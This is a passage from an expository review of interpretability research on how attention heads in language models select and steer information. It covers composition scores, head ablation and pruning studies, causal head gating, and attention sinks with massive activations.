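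To test whether the model itself uses the channels in this way, which setting them to artificial values doesn't prove, the researchers also patched the channels' values between closely matched sentences. This removed 97.5% of the model's logit gap between the names and reversed its answer in 35% of cases. The channels' directions were read from the weights, but their effect was fairly close to that of a vector other researchers had optimised specifically for this task, which removed 111.5% of the gap and reversed 45.1% of answers.

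The same channels also affect a task without names. In the "laundry list" task, one sentence lists some objects, a second repeats all but one of them in a new order, and the model has to supply the missing one. With more than two objects, adjusting one channel could only move the mover head's attention to the first or the last. Adjusting three channels could direct it to any object in a short list, because each list position had its own region of the three-dimensional space. At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

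Merullo and colleagues then set the channels to the region for the correct object. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it rose to about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. As in the colours task, they had to know the answer's position to choose the region. The result suggests that the mover head could often have retrieved the right object if the channels had carried the right signal, but not that the model can find that signal unaided.

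In ordinary web text, the inhibition heads are active mainly in lists and other places where the writer should avoid repeating something. Their role is broader than the names task, but still coherent. This is some evidence for specificity, which the tracing experiments largely did not provide.

The method did not work everywhere. No single piece stood out in the key composition between a previous-token head and an induction head. Merullo and colleagues also could not calculate clean query or key scores for models that use rotary embedding (RoPE), as many newer models do. RoPE encodes position by rotating the queries and keys, so the query-key product depends on the distance between two positions.

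### A map of a whole model

The channels above were easier to find because earlier work had already identified the heads involved. Wang instead computed the whole-matrix score for every pair of components that could communicate, without choosing a behaviour first. Wang did this for seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has 633 million pairs, including those with MLP neurons, and scoring them takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, but its query and key scores leave out the rotation.

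Depending on the model, 70 to 89% of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations from chance. In GPT-2 small, 61% of pairs were above chance for query composition and 27% below. For value composition, only 25% were above and 65% below, so most heads' values tend to draw less than chance on what earlier heads write. Before training, only 2 to 3% of pairs are that far from chance in each direction. In the two Pythia models that Wang followed through training, most of the high scores for queries and keys appeared within the first 1,000 steps, and most of the below-chance scores developed later.

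When most earlier heads match a later head's queries better than chance, a score above chance does little to narrow the search for controllers. Wang therefore compared each pair of heads with other pairs that had the same type of composition and were the same number of layers apart. In GPT-2 small, this left 1,051 of 28,512 possible links between heads.

A standard algorithm for grouping densely linked items sorted the heads into five communities. One community, with 30 heads, contained all five of the model's clearest induction heads and two of its three name movers. The same previous-token head had the highest key-composition score of any earlier head for each of those induction heads, as the usual account of induction predicts. Merullo and colleagues found no dominant piece in this type of connection, so the channel may be spread over many directions.

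Wang tested this community with mean ablation. The model reads 128 random tokens followed by the same tokens again, and the induction gain is how much its prediction loss falls on the repeat. Removing all 30 heads reduced the gain by 94.7% in GPT-2 small, while removing the same number of random heads from each layer reduced it by 2 to 3%. The table gives the reduction in six models. Values above 100% mean that the model predicted the repeat worse than the first 128 tokens.

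| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads removed | Whole community removed | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
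| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Removing only the five clearest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain. Picking out heads by their attention patterns missed much of the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, removing the community's other 25 heads but keeping those five destroyed 72.9% of the gain.

The controls are convincing only in some of the models. Pythia-2.8B's community holds 443 of its 1,024 heads, or 43%, which is not a small part of the model. It also includes more than half the heads in 17 layers, so a control with the same number of heads in each layer must include some of the community's own. Wang's layer-matched control shared 222 heads with the community and destroyed 90.5% of the gain. The control drawn from outside the community destroyed only 2.9%, but it could not match the layers, so it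 can't show how much of the damage comes from losing most of the heads in certain layers. In GPT-Neo, random heads did nearly as much damage as the community, and Wang does not count that model as evidence. GPT-2 small and medium give the cleanest results.

The map also led to a much smaller target, two directions of the residual stream. To find them, Wang pooled the reading and writing directions of all heads with the model's input and output matrices, and identified the ten directions they use most. Wang then picked the two most strongly tied to a token's position compared with its identity. For GPT-2, both steps use only the weights. Pythia has no position matrix, so the second step uses activations from random text.

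Deleting these two directions at every layer destroyed 82 to 96% of the induction gain in six models, excluding GPT-Neo, while deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%. The loss on the repeat rose almost to the level of the first pass, which shows that copying stopped. The two directions are necessary for induction but far from specific to it, since deleting them also raised the models' loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. In Pythia-6.9B the rise was 8.6 nats, which divides the typical probability of the correct next token by more than 5,000.

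### Possible traffic and actual traffic

A high composition score shows that one component could influence another, but not that any text makes it do so. Wang therefore describes the map as one of potential connections.

Merullo and colleagues searched GPT-2 small's weights for further heads that might steer the mover head, and the strongest new candidate was head 3 in layer 8. It seems to attend to words that would plausibly come next. For example, it attends to "pork" much more after "I see the pork. I am eating" than when the second sentence is "I am drinking". Yet removing its best-matched piece changed the inhibition score in the names task by less than 0.01. On text where the head is active, adding a large multiple of that piece's output to the residual stream moved the mover head's attention only slightly and inconsistently. The head may steer copying in some other setting, but its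 weights don't indicate which.

A strong connection can also be an accident. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They multiplied the matrices along each route to get a single "virtual weight" for every link, such as the one from an input token to a possible next token. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any next token promotes "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight worsens any prediction it affects.

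Such interference weights arise because the model passes many links through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so strengthening one link can alter unrelated ones. Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effect on the output and, for a sample of weights, the effect on the loss. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. The weights that determine attention scores followed the same pattern, although their effects were generally smaller.

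One feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and those weights do help. But size alone doesn't distinguish this case from the misleading case of "utions". The same caution applies to composition scores, because they come from the same kind of matrix product through the residual stream.

Several methods combine the weights with a run of the model, in order to find the signals that a head responds to on a particular prompt. They split the head's query-key matrix into its singular pieces, which turns the attention score into a sum. Leaving aside bias terms and the constant by which a head divides its scores,

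score(i, j) = Σ s_k × (x_i · u_k) × (x_j · v_k)

Here x_i and x_j are the residual streams at the reading position and at the position being read. The kth piece has strength s_k and compares the stream at i along direction u_k with the stream at j along v_k. The weights supply the directions, and the prompt determines how much of each is present.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) used this decomposition to filter the inputs to GPT-2's heads in the names task and trace which earlier heads changed a later head's attention score. Most of these links also affected the model's ability to do the task.

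In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) aim to isolate signals that have a provable causal effect on a head's attention. They call these signals attention-causal. Each is a low-dimensional feature that one component writes at a token and a later head reads at the same token. Their method finds a circuit for a prompt in one run of the model, whereas path patching needs repeated runs for every head it tests. They also report a surprising degree of coordination among heads across the model.

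*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes a refined version, ACC++, which treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a candidate signal. For the query of a layer-9 head in GPT-2 small, the 108 earlier heads alone give 108 × 64 = 6,912 candidates. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their effect on one chosen attention weight, then searches for a small set whose removal would push that weight below a threshold. It calculates the softmax instead of stopping at the attention scores, which leads to much smaller circuits.

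These methods fit the definition of a controlling component better than composition scores do, because they test whether attention to a particular token depends on a particular signal. The causal claim covers only the attention weight on the prompt tested, not whether that attention affects the answer.

### Whether the head is the right unit

All of these methods treat the head as the unit of attention, but the boundaries between heads may not match the functions a model has learned. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) divided up the weights without assuming this match. They trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Their method, parameter decomposition, trains the pieces so that few are needed on any given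 input, whereas singular value decomposition chooses its rank-one pieces from the matrix alone.

A second network predicts which pieces are necessary at each token. The method then removes the others in combinations, some random and some chosen to do as much damage as possible, and penalises any change in the model's output. The pieces must also add up to the original weights. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and on average 205 were necessary at each token.

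Most of the query and key pieces spanned several heads. In the second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token and would ordinarily count as the layer's previous-token head. Braun and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece that are strongest in this head but also present in others. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and no other query piece had a comparable effect. Cancelling the interaction between the two pieces removed that attention in every head that had shown it, whereas ablating only the one head would have left part of the mechanism intact.

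The same head also directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. It does this when the query piece that directs attention to recent tokens interacts with a key piece for punctuation and line breaks. The query piece is necessary at 96.7% of tokens, so even this finer unit isn't specific to one selection. It seems to direct attention backward in general, and the key pieces determine which earlier tokens receive it.

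Other pieces are more selective. One query piece, found mainly in a single head, responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is strongly active in both "she is" and "there is", but usually has an effect only in the second, where a key piece for "there" or "it" matches it. Whether the head attends therefore depends on both pieces, and the activity of either one alone predicts this poorly.

Parameter decomposition fits the original model only approximately. When only the necessary pieces are kept, the loss rises from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model reached after 8 to 12% of its training. Removing the other pieces is not always safe. A 20-step search for a damaging combination produced a KL divergence (a standard measure of how far the output differs from the original) of 0.83, and a 160-step search produced 25.3. Braun and colleagues argue that a faithful decomposition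 need not withstand every possible combination, which leaves open how much robustness to require.

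## Switching heads off and measuring what is lost

Researchers were removing attention heads years before they began to map the channels between heads. Most of these ablation studies compare only the model's score on a task before and after the removal. A large drop means the model needs those heads for that task, but it doesn't show whether they select information themselves or steer what other heads select. Checking other heads' attention weights as well would distinguish the two, but few studies do this, and most of the heads those few have located are selecting heads.

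### The pruning studies of 2019

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads in two trained models. One translated English into French, and the other was BERT, an early language model from Google, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, has 96 heads. When heads were removed one at a time, only 8 made a statistically significant difference, and removing 4 of those improved the translations. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and no single removal lowered that score by more than 0.53 points.

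Removing many heads at once did more harm than removing one. Michel and colleagues ranked all the heads by how much a small change in each head's gate affected the model's loss, then removed them starting with the least important. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without noticeable harm, after which performance fell sharply. Most heads had to stay even though nearly any one of them could be removed alone, as one would expect if heads can compensate for each other's loss.

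Most layers still worked with only their best head, but keeping just one head in the translation model's last layer of attention to the source sentence lowered its score by 13.56 points. In a smaller translation model, heads were about equally important during the first two passes through the training data. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85 to 90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed, so the unequal importance of heads develops during training.

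Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model and lost 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, an easier task, keeping 4 heads was enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. To choose which heads to remove, they multiplied each head's output by a trainable gate, penalised the expected number of open gates, and continued training until nearly every gate was fully open or fully closed.

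The difference between 20% and 79% comes largely from that extra training. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder, which produces the translation, so that it could not take over the work of the removed heads. But they let the encoder adapt, so its remaining heads could take over that work. Their figure therefore shows how few heads the network needs after adapting. Michel's lower figure is a better measure of what a trained network relies on.

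Voita and colleagues had also labelled heads by where they attend. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. They called it syntactic if its largest weight fell on a word's grammatical partner clearly more often than a guess based on the usual distance between such words would. In the subtitles model, the best head for linking objects to their verbs was right 84% of the time, compared with 46% for the guess. Positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed, and a model cut to 17 heads still had every type. Heads with recognisable attention patterns therefore seemed to be the important ones. All of them are selecting heads, since the labels describe where a head attends without explaining what makes it attend there.

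Later theoretical work suggests why heads can be both specialised and removable. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that dividing a fixed total key size among several heads reduces interference between the relations they store, but that heads with very small keys can represent too little. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a toy model in which variants of the softmax let irrelevant heads reduce their attention. Pruning this model can leave roughly one head for each hidden feature in the data.

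Newer language models tolerate losing a single head less well. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed one head from the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and accuracy fell by 81.3 percentage points in mathematics, 63.4 in coding and 37.9 on general benchmarks. The damaged model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, and it answered every problem in one coding set with the same function for testing prime numbers. They found heads like this, which they call "universal heads", in the first two layers of all three Llama models they tested and two of the three Qwen models.

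One universal head attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text. Bair and colleagues suggest that this head may help concentrate attention there, which would make it a controlling component, but they say this needs deeper analysis. Even if they are right, the head would fail the specificity test because removing it harms so many tasks.

All the models in their study also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values but have separate queries. A component that alters a shared key can therefore redirect several heads at once, whereas in older designs each head has its own keys.

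### Heads chosen by where they attend

In a common procedure, the experimenter scores every head by how closely it follows a given attention pattern, ablates the highest-scoring heads, and compares the damage with that from ablating other heads. Ablating induction heads, for example, impaired in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from material in the prompt, in models of several sizes and designs. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, credit this result to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Wang's experiments on the induction community showed that the damage varies widely between models.

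Induction heads are selecting heads, and the previous-token heads that feed their keys are the controlling components. Researchers have also identified heads that retrieve information from long texts and heads that suppress copying, and Bair and colleagues list others.

Rivière and Trott used ambiguous nouns to check whether heads keep such a pattern when the prompt changes. A lamb is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", so a model has to use the adjective to tell the meanings apart. They compared the distance between a model's two representations of each noun with people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for Pythia-14M, which has 24 heads, and 52% for Pythia-410M, which has 384.

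In Pythia-14M, the head that attended most strongly from the noun to the adjective gave it 0.76 of its attention on average. But in phrases like "friendly sort of lamb" it mostly attended to "of", so it seems mainly to attend to the previous word. Another head in the same layer still attended to the adjective in these phrases. When a verb settled the noun's meaning, as in "He polished the case", a largely different set of heads attended to the verb. Pythia-410M had several heads that attended to the clue in all these versions, whether it was an adjective or a verb.

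Rivière and Trott ablated a head by setting its query and key matrices to zero. This removes the text's influence on where the head attends but leaves its value matrix intact, so it tests the selection more directly than silencing the whole head. As controls, they ablated heads in the same layer that attended less to the clue.

In Pythia-14M, ablating the target heads removed 21 percentage points more of the intact model's performance than ablating the controls, averaged over training. Resetting the matrices to their values at the first training step, instead of to zero, gave a difference of 33 points. In Pythia-410M, the difference was tiny when averaged over layers and absent in the best-performing layer. The larger model's heads fit the description of a disambiguation head much better, but its performance depended little on any one of them. Rivière and Trott suspect that the heads' functions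 overlap. They also leave open whether the heads would attend to "marinated" just as strongly in "marinated pork", where there is nothing to disambiguate.

### Naming an object and finding it

Vision-language models answer questions about images, so researchers can compare two selections from the same image. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) asked InternVL-3.5 and two versions of LLaVA-1.5 to name the objects in a photograph (classification) and to give the coordinates of a box around one of them (localisation).

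They ranked the heads by activation patching, which meant copying each head's output from a run on a photograph that contained the object into a run on a copy with the object painted out. They used 50 such photographs. A head's score was the share of the gap between the two runs that its output closed, measured by how well the model predicted the correct answer. Only a few heads closed much of the gap. The highest-ranked heads mostly differed between the two tasks, and the two top-ten lists shared two heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL.

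Schaumlöffel and colleagues then zeroed heads in order of rank and measured localisation. Removing the localisation heads did much more harm than removing heads with scores near zero, as expected. But removing the classification heads also caused a strong drop. The researchers conclude that the models first identify an object and then work out its extent, so localisation fails when identification does. Blocking attention to the object in groups of layers showed that both tasks depended on the same early layers and that localisation also depended on later ones, which supports this order.

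Little overlap between two lists of heads is therefore weak evidence that two functions are independent. Some of the damage may simply come from shared heads, since the lists overlap more further down. The top 50 for each task shared 15 to 20 heads, depending on the model. The control heads had low scores but may have come from different layers. A double dissociation would require showing that classification survives without the localisation heads, but the ablations measured only localisation.

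The classification heads could be controllers whose output helps determine where the localisation heads attend, or they could equally supply the object's identity as content that later components need. Path patching from the classification heads into the localisation heads' queries and keys could distinguish these possibilities, but zeroing whole heads cannot.

### Finding task heads with fewer runs

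Testing heads one at a time is slow in a large model. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so finding the most damaging one, removing it and repeating the search until five are gone takes 5,120 evaluations. Bair and colleagues cut this to between 100 and 200 in most of their comparisons by switching off many heads at once in different combinations and working out each head's effect from the results. This is an application of compressed sensing, a method for recovering a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements:

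y = β₀ + Φx + ε

Each entry of y is the model's accuracy in one run. The matching row of Φ has a 1 for each head that was off and a 0 for each head that was on. The unknown x holds the effect of removing each head, β₀ is the baseline accuracy, and ε covers everything else, including interactions between heads. A regression that favours solutions with few nonzero effects estimates x. If only k of N heads matter and their effects are additive, the number of runs needed grows roughly as k log(N/k). Bair and colleagues got steadier estimates when every head was off in about the same number of runs.

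The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after zeroing the top five heads for school mathematics problems or for coding. "General" is the average across four benchmarks of reading, common sense and knowledge.

| Model | Mathematics heads off: mathematics | Mathematics heads off: general | Coding heads off: coding | Coding heads off: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −22.8 | −1.0 | −6.9 | −1.2 |
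| Llama-3.2-3B | −40.8 | −1.3 | −10.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −40.6 | −1.0 | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −31.7 | −0.7 | −49.0 | −1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −60.5 | −1.0 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | −23.3 | −0.2 | −36.0 | −2.2 |

This is some of the best evidence for specificity at the level of heads. The heads also mattered beyond the benchmark that identified them. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the heads found on word problems lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points. But Bair and colleagues filtered out the universal heads before choosing the top five, which excluded the worst failures of specificity. They also conclude that larger models localise capabilities more strongly, but the table supports this only in part, since the largest Qwen model lost less in mathematics than the smallest.

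Two heads accounted for most of the loss in math performance in Llama-3.1-8B, and removing them alone cut performance by 35%. Earlier research found that one tends to attend to the first number in an arithmetic expression and the other to the second. They are selecting heads, and the ablation does not show what directs them to the numbers. They are also not sufficient for the task, since the model did badly when Bair and colleagues kept the task heads but removed most of the others.

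The search is less reliable further down the ranking. With 100 runs, it found on average a third of the five heads that one-at-a-time testing ranked highest, and with 300 runs it found about half. Bair and colleagues attribute this to the small effects of the heads below the top two.

A task's format can also mislead researchers about what a head does. In the two smaller Llama models, removing certain heads lowered accuracy on two multiple-choice knowledge tests to near chance while preserving performance on other benchmarks. These heads seem to help the model answer that style of question, but an experimenter who used only one of the tests might have concluded that they store knowledge of its subject.

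### Heads chosen by what they write

In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) represent a concept as a direction in the residual stream. They measure how closely each head's output points in that direction on relevant examples and take the few closest heads as the concept's module. They then multiply the output of every head in the module by the same factor.

In Gemma-2-2B-it, a small language model from Google, the module for the French language had five heads, all in layer 16 or later. Multiplying the heads' output by −1 reduced the share of French questions that the model answered in French from 85.35% to 1.66%. But this reverses the output, which pushes the model away from French. The usual test of necessity would have been to zero the heads, which could have a much smaller effect.

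The modules were not always specific to one concept. After the same reversal of a "San Francisco" module, the model listed New York City and London as cities in California. Su and colleagues suspect that the direction they used for the concept mixes several meanings.

Amplifying a five-head "reasoning" module slightly raised accuracy on school mathematics problems, from 84.61% to 85.44% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 54.36% to 56.71% in Gemma-7B. Su and colleagues chose the amplification factors, 1.4 and 1.2, by trying several values, and they built the concept direction from questions in the benchmark's own test set, though without the answers. Because the gains are small, those choices may account for part of them.

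Su and colleagues also applied the method to a vision transformer that sorts photographs into categories. As the factor applied to just three heads per category fell from 1 to −1, the model rapidly stopped recognising the chosen category, while its error on the others rose by less. They suggest that these additional errors occur mainly in categories similar to the chosen one.

Choosing heads by their output favours those that put an answer into its final form. The module for tabby cats lies mostly in the network's last layers, so it has few or no later heads to steer. The results show that an experimenter can control a model's output by scaling a few heads, but they don't identify the parts that control attention inside the model.

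### Causal head gating

Each method so far ranks heads by some measure and then ablates the highest-ranked ones. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a gate to every head at once. The model's weights stay frozen, so fitting involves only one parameter per head and takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. The gates don't vary with the input, so they are an experimental tool and don't correspond to a controller inside the network.

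The fit minimises

loss(G) = −Σ log P(correct text | prompt, G) − λ × Σ σ⁻¹(G_h)

The first sum runs over the examples of a task and favours gate values that help the model predict the correct text. The second runs over the heads and uses σ⁻¹, the inverse of the sigmoid, which grows as a gate opens and is clipped to keep it finite. A positive λ therefore pushes gates towards 1, and a negative λ pushes them towards 0. This push is weak enough that the first sum dominates wherever a head affects the task.

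The nudge is necessary because a gate near 1 is ambiguous. The head may be essential, or it may make no difference, in which case nothing pushes the gate down. To tell these cases apart, Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with λ at zero, then continue from that point twice, once with a positive λ, which gives the gates G⁺, and once with a negative λ, which gives G⁻. If a head matters, its gate ends up at the same value both times, but if it doesn't, the gate moves in whichever direction λ nudges it.

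| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score for the role | Predicted effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | No change |

For example, a head with a G⁺ of 0.9 and a G⁻ of 0.2 scores 0.2 for facilitating, 0.1 for interfering and 0.72 for irrelevant. Nam and colleagues tested the labels in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on syntax, common-sense questions and mathematics. Ablating heads in order of each score changed the probability of the correct text as expected from the table.

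The scores also agreed with activation patching, which earlier researchers had used to identify heads that complete abstract patterns such as ABA. Some of these heads turn words into abstract symbols, others work out which symbol comes next, and retrieval heads fetch the word that symbol stands for. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, these heads had much higher facilitating scores than the rest. To get this result, Nam and colleagues took each head's highest score over 20 fits, because a head could be facilitating in one fit and irrelevant in another.

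This inconsistency is the study's most important result for modular control. The study repeated every fit with 10 random seeds. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads scored at least 0.5 as facilitating or interfering in at least one seed. In syntax, 68 to 73% of heads, depending on the model, were facilitating in at least one seed, but only 0.7 to 1.5% were in all ten. At most 0.2% interfered in all ten, so fewer than 2% of heads had a consistent effect on syntax.

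On average, 25.6% of heads were facilitating for syntax. If the same heads had been facilitating in every seed, the shares for "at least once" and "every time" would both be about 26%. If a random quarter of the heads had been facilitating in each seed, about 95% would have been facilitating at least once and practically none every time. The actual figures are closer to the random case. Since 51 to 59% of heads interfered with syntax in at least one seed, at least 19% of the heads in every model must have received both labels.

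Nam and colleagues infer that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Simpler redundancy could explain part of the pattern. If two heads do the same job and the task needs only one, a fit that favours closed gates can shut either. If each fit shuts one of the two at random, each head has a 1 in 1,024 chance of staying open in all ten fits. Both heads would then look unstable even though neither had changed what it computes.

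For mathematics, by contrast, between 18.3% and 38.3% of heads were facilitating in every seed, which suggests that the models have fewer substitutes for these heads. This fits the heavy damage Bair and colleagues caused by removing five mathematics heads, though it also means that many more than five heads contribute.

### Separating two ways of learning a task

Nam and colleagues also looked for heads that a model needs for one version of a task and can spare in another. A model can learn that it should produce antonyms from ten worked examples or from a written instruction. For this comparison, they fit a single set of gates to a contrastive loss:

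contrastive loss = loss on the version to keep − loss on the version to lose

A low value requires the model to do well on one version and badly on the other. They fit the gates on five simple word tasks, such as antonyms and English-to-French translation, and tested them on a sixth. Gates that suppressed learning from examples on the five tasks also reduced accuracy with examples to zero on the sixth, while accuracy with instructions stayed well above zero in most cases. Gates fitted the opposite way removed instruction following and generally spared learning from examples.

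The two abilities could be separated more cleanly for some tasks than for others. For turning singular nouns into plurals, suppressing instruction following lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0% and accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%. Suppressing learning from examples lowered accuracy with examples to 0%, but it also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%. Across the six tasks, performance with instructions held up in three when learning from examples was suppressed, and performance with examples held up in four when instruction following was suppressed. Some heads probably help both to identify a task and to carry it out.

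The two mechanisms can be separable even though individual heads change roles from one fit to the next, because the seed result is about individual heads and the contrastive result is about sets. Suppose either head 1 or head 2 is enough for learning from examples, and either head 3 or head 4 is enough for instruction following. No single head is necessary, so repeated fits that look for a small sufficient set will pick different ones. Closing the gates on heads 1 and 2 together removes learning from examples and leaves instruction following intact. The contrastive fit searches for such a combination, and it has to block every route to the version it suppresses, whereas an ordinary fit needs to keep only one route open.

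The heads that the contrastive fit suppresses are plausible controllers of attention. A model that infers "give the antonym" from examples has to pass the task to the components that produce the antonym. It could do this by changing where later heads attend, or by writing the task into the residual stream for later MLPs to use, with no effect on attention. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it can't distinguish the two. Closing the same gates and recording the later heads' attention weights would directly test whether the suppressed heads change attention.

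## How attention sinks let a head select nothing

A trained head can switch itself off on some tokens, without an experimenter closing a gate, by attending to a position whose value vector is close to zero. It must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to copy, because the softmax weights always add up to one. Researchers call a position that draws heavy attention but contributes little content an attention sink. In language models, this is usually the first token.

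Suppose a head can read the first token and two later words, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1, 5 and 5. With scores of 6, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.995, 0.0025 and 0.0025, and the head's output has a length of at most 0.12, so the head is effectively off. Without the first token, each word would get a weight of 0.5, and the output could be up to 5 long. The head turns on for the next token if that token's query raises one word's score to 10. That word then gets a weight of 0.98, and the output is about 4.9 long.

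Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a strong sink must have a small value vector if the head's output is to stay small. If the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, no value vector is longer than V, and the output is no longer than δ, then

length of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink receives 99% of the attention, V is 5, and the output has length at most 0.1, then the sink's value vector has length at most 0.15.

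### Active and dormant heads

Xiao and colleagues (2023) described attention sinks in language models. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) called a head dormant when it attends to a sink and adds almost nothing to the residual stream. They found a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that attends to many positions in computer code but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia articles.

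To study how this arises, they trained a transformer with one layer and one head on sequences of characters. Three of the characters were triggers, and the character after a trigger was always a copy of the one before it. After any other character, the next one was drawn from fixed probabilities that depended only on the current character. The MLP learned these probabilities and the head learned the copying. On non-trigger characters, the head attended to the start token, whose value vector had become small. Zeroing the attention layer made the copying worse than random guessing but did not affect the other predictions, so the head was contributing almost nothing to them.

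Guo and colleagues' analysis suggests that a sink token's high attention and small value vector reinforce each other during training. The softmax moves attention towards the token whose value vector does the least harm, and the more attention that token receives, the more training shrinks its value vector.

In a one-layer model, no earlier component can direct the head, so Guo and colleagues also trained a three-layer version. In this model, the start token's vector became extremely long after the first layer. When they zeroed that layer, the vector's length, the next head's attention scores and the start token's value all returned to normal. The first layer was therefore one component that controlled the head's dormancy.

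### How a few large activations create the sink

Large language models have similar extreme vectors. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for a short prompt, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in LLaMA2-7B's residual stream are huge. They lie in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages about 2,557, whereas a typical number is about 0.2. These "massive activations" appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and remain nearly constant until layer 30. From layer 3 onwards, most attention goes to the tokens that carry them.

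Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how these activations produce a sink in the Llama and Qwen families:

1. The first token can attend only to itself. Attention therefore transforms its vector in the same fixed way for every prompt, and this turns the vector towards one particular direction.
2. One or two early MLPs strongly amplify any vector that points in this direction, and write the result into a few dimensions. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer does this.
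3. Before each later attention layer, the model normalises the vector by dividing it by its length and multiplying by a constant. The huge entries dominate the length, so everything else shrinks to almost nothing.
4. A head's key matrix turns the resulting near-constant vector into a near-constant key. In heads with a sink, most queries match this key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens.

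The third step can be checked by hand. LLaMA2-7B uses vectors of 4,096 entries. If one entry is 2,557, another is −1,507 and the rest are about 0.2, normalisation turns these values into about 55, −32 and 0.004. This leaves hardly any of the token's original meaning for the heads to use.

In seven models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in the text, so position matters far more than meaning. *House of Cards* (2024) reports an exception in Mistral-7B, where they appear at the first full stop instead, unless the text begins with a special start marker. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to a single layer and finds that the affected token's vector then stays much the same across layers and inputs. Partly relaxing this rigidity improved performance on several tasks.

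### Zeroing the activations and fixing them at their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear, then ran the rest of the model without further changes. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy |
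|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized activations did no harm. Few parts of a language model are as easy to locate or as necessary as the unusually large activations. But they fail the test of specificity, because removing them destroys the model's ability to predict text instead of disabling only one selection.

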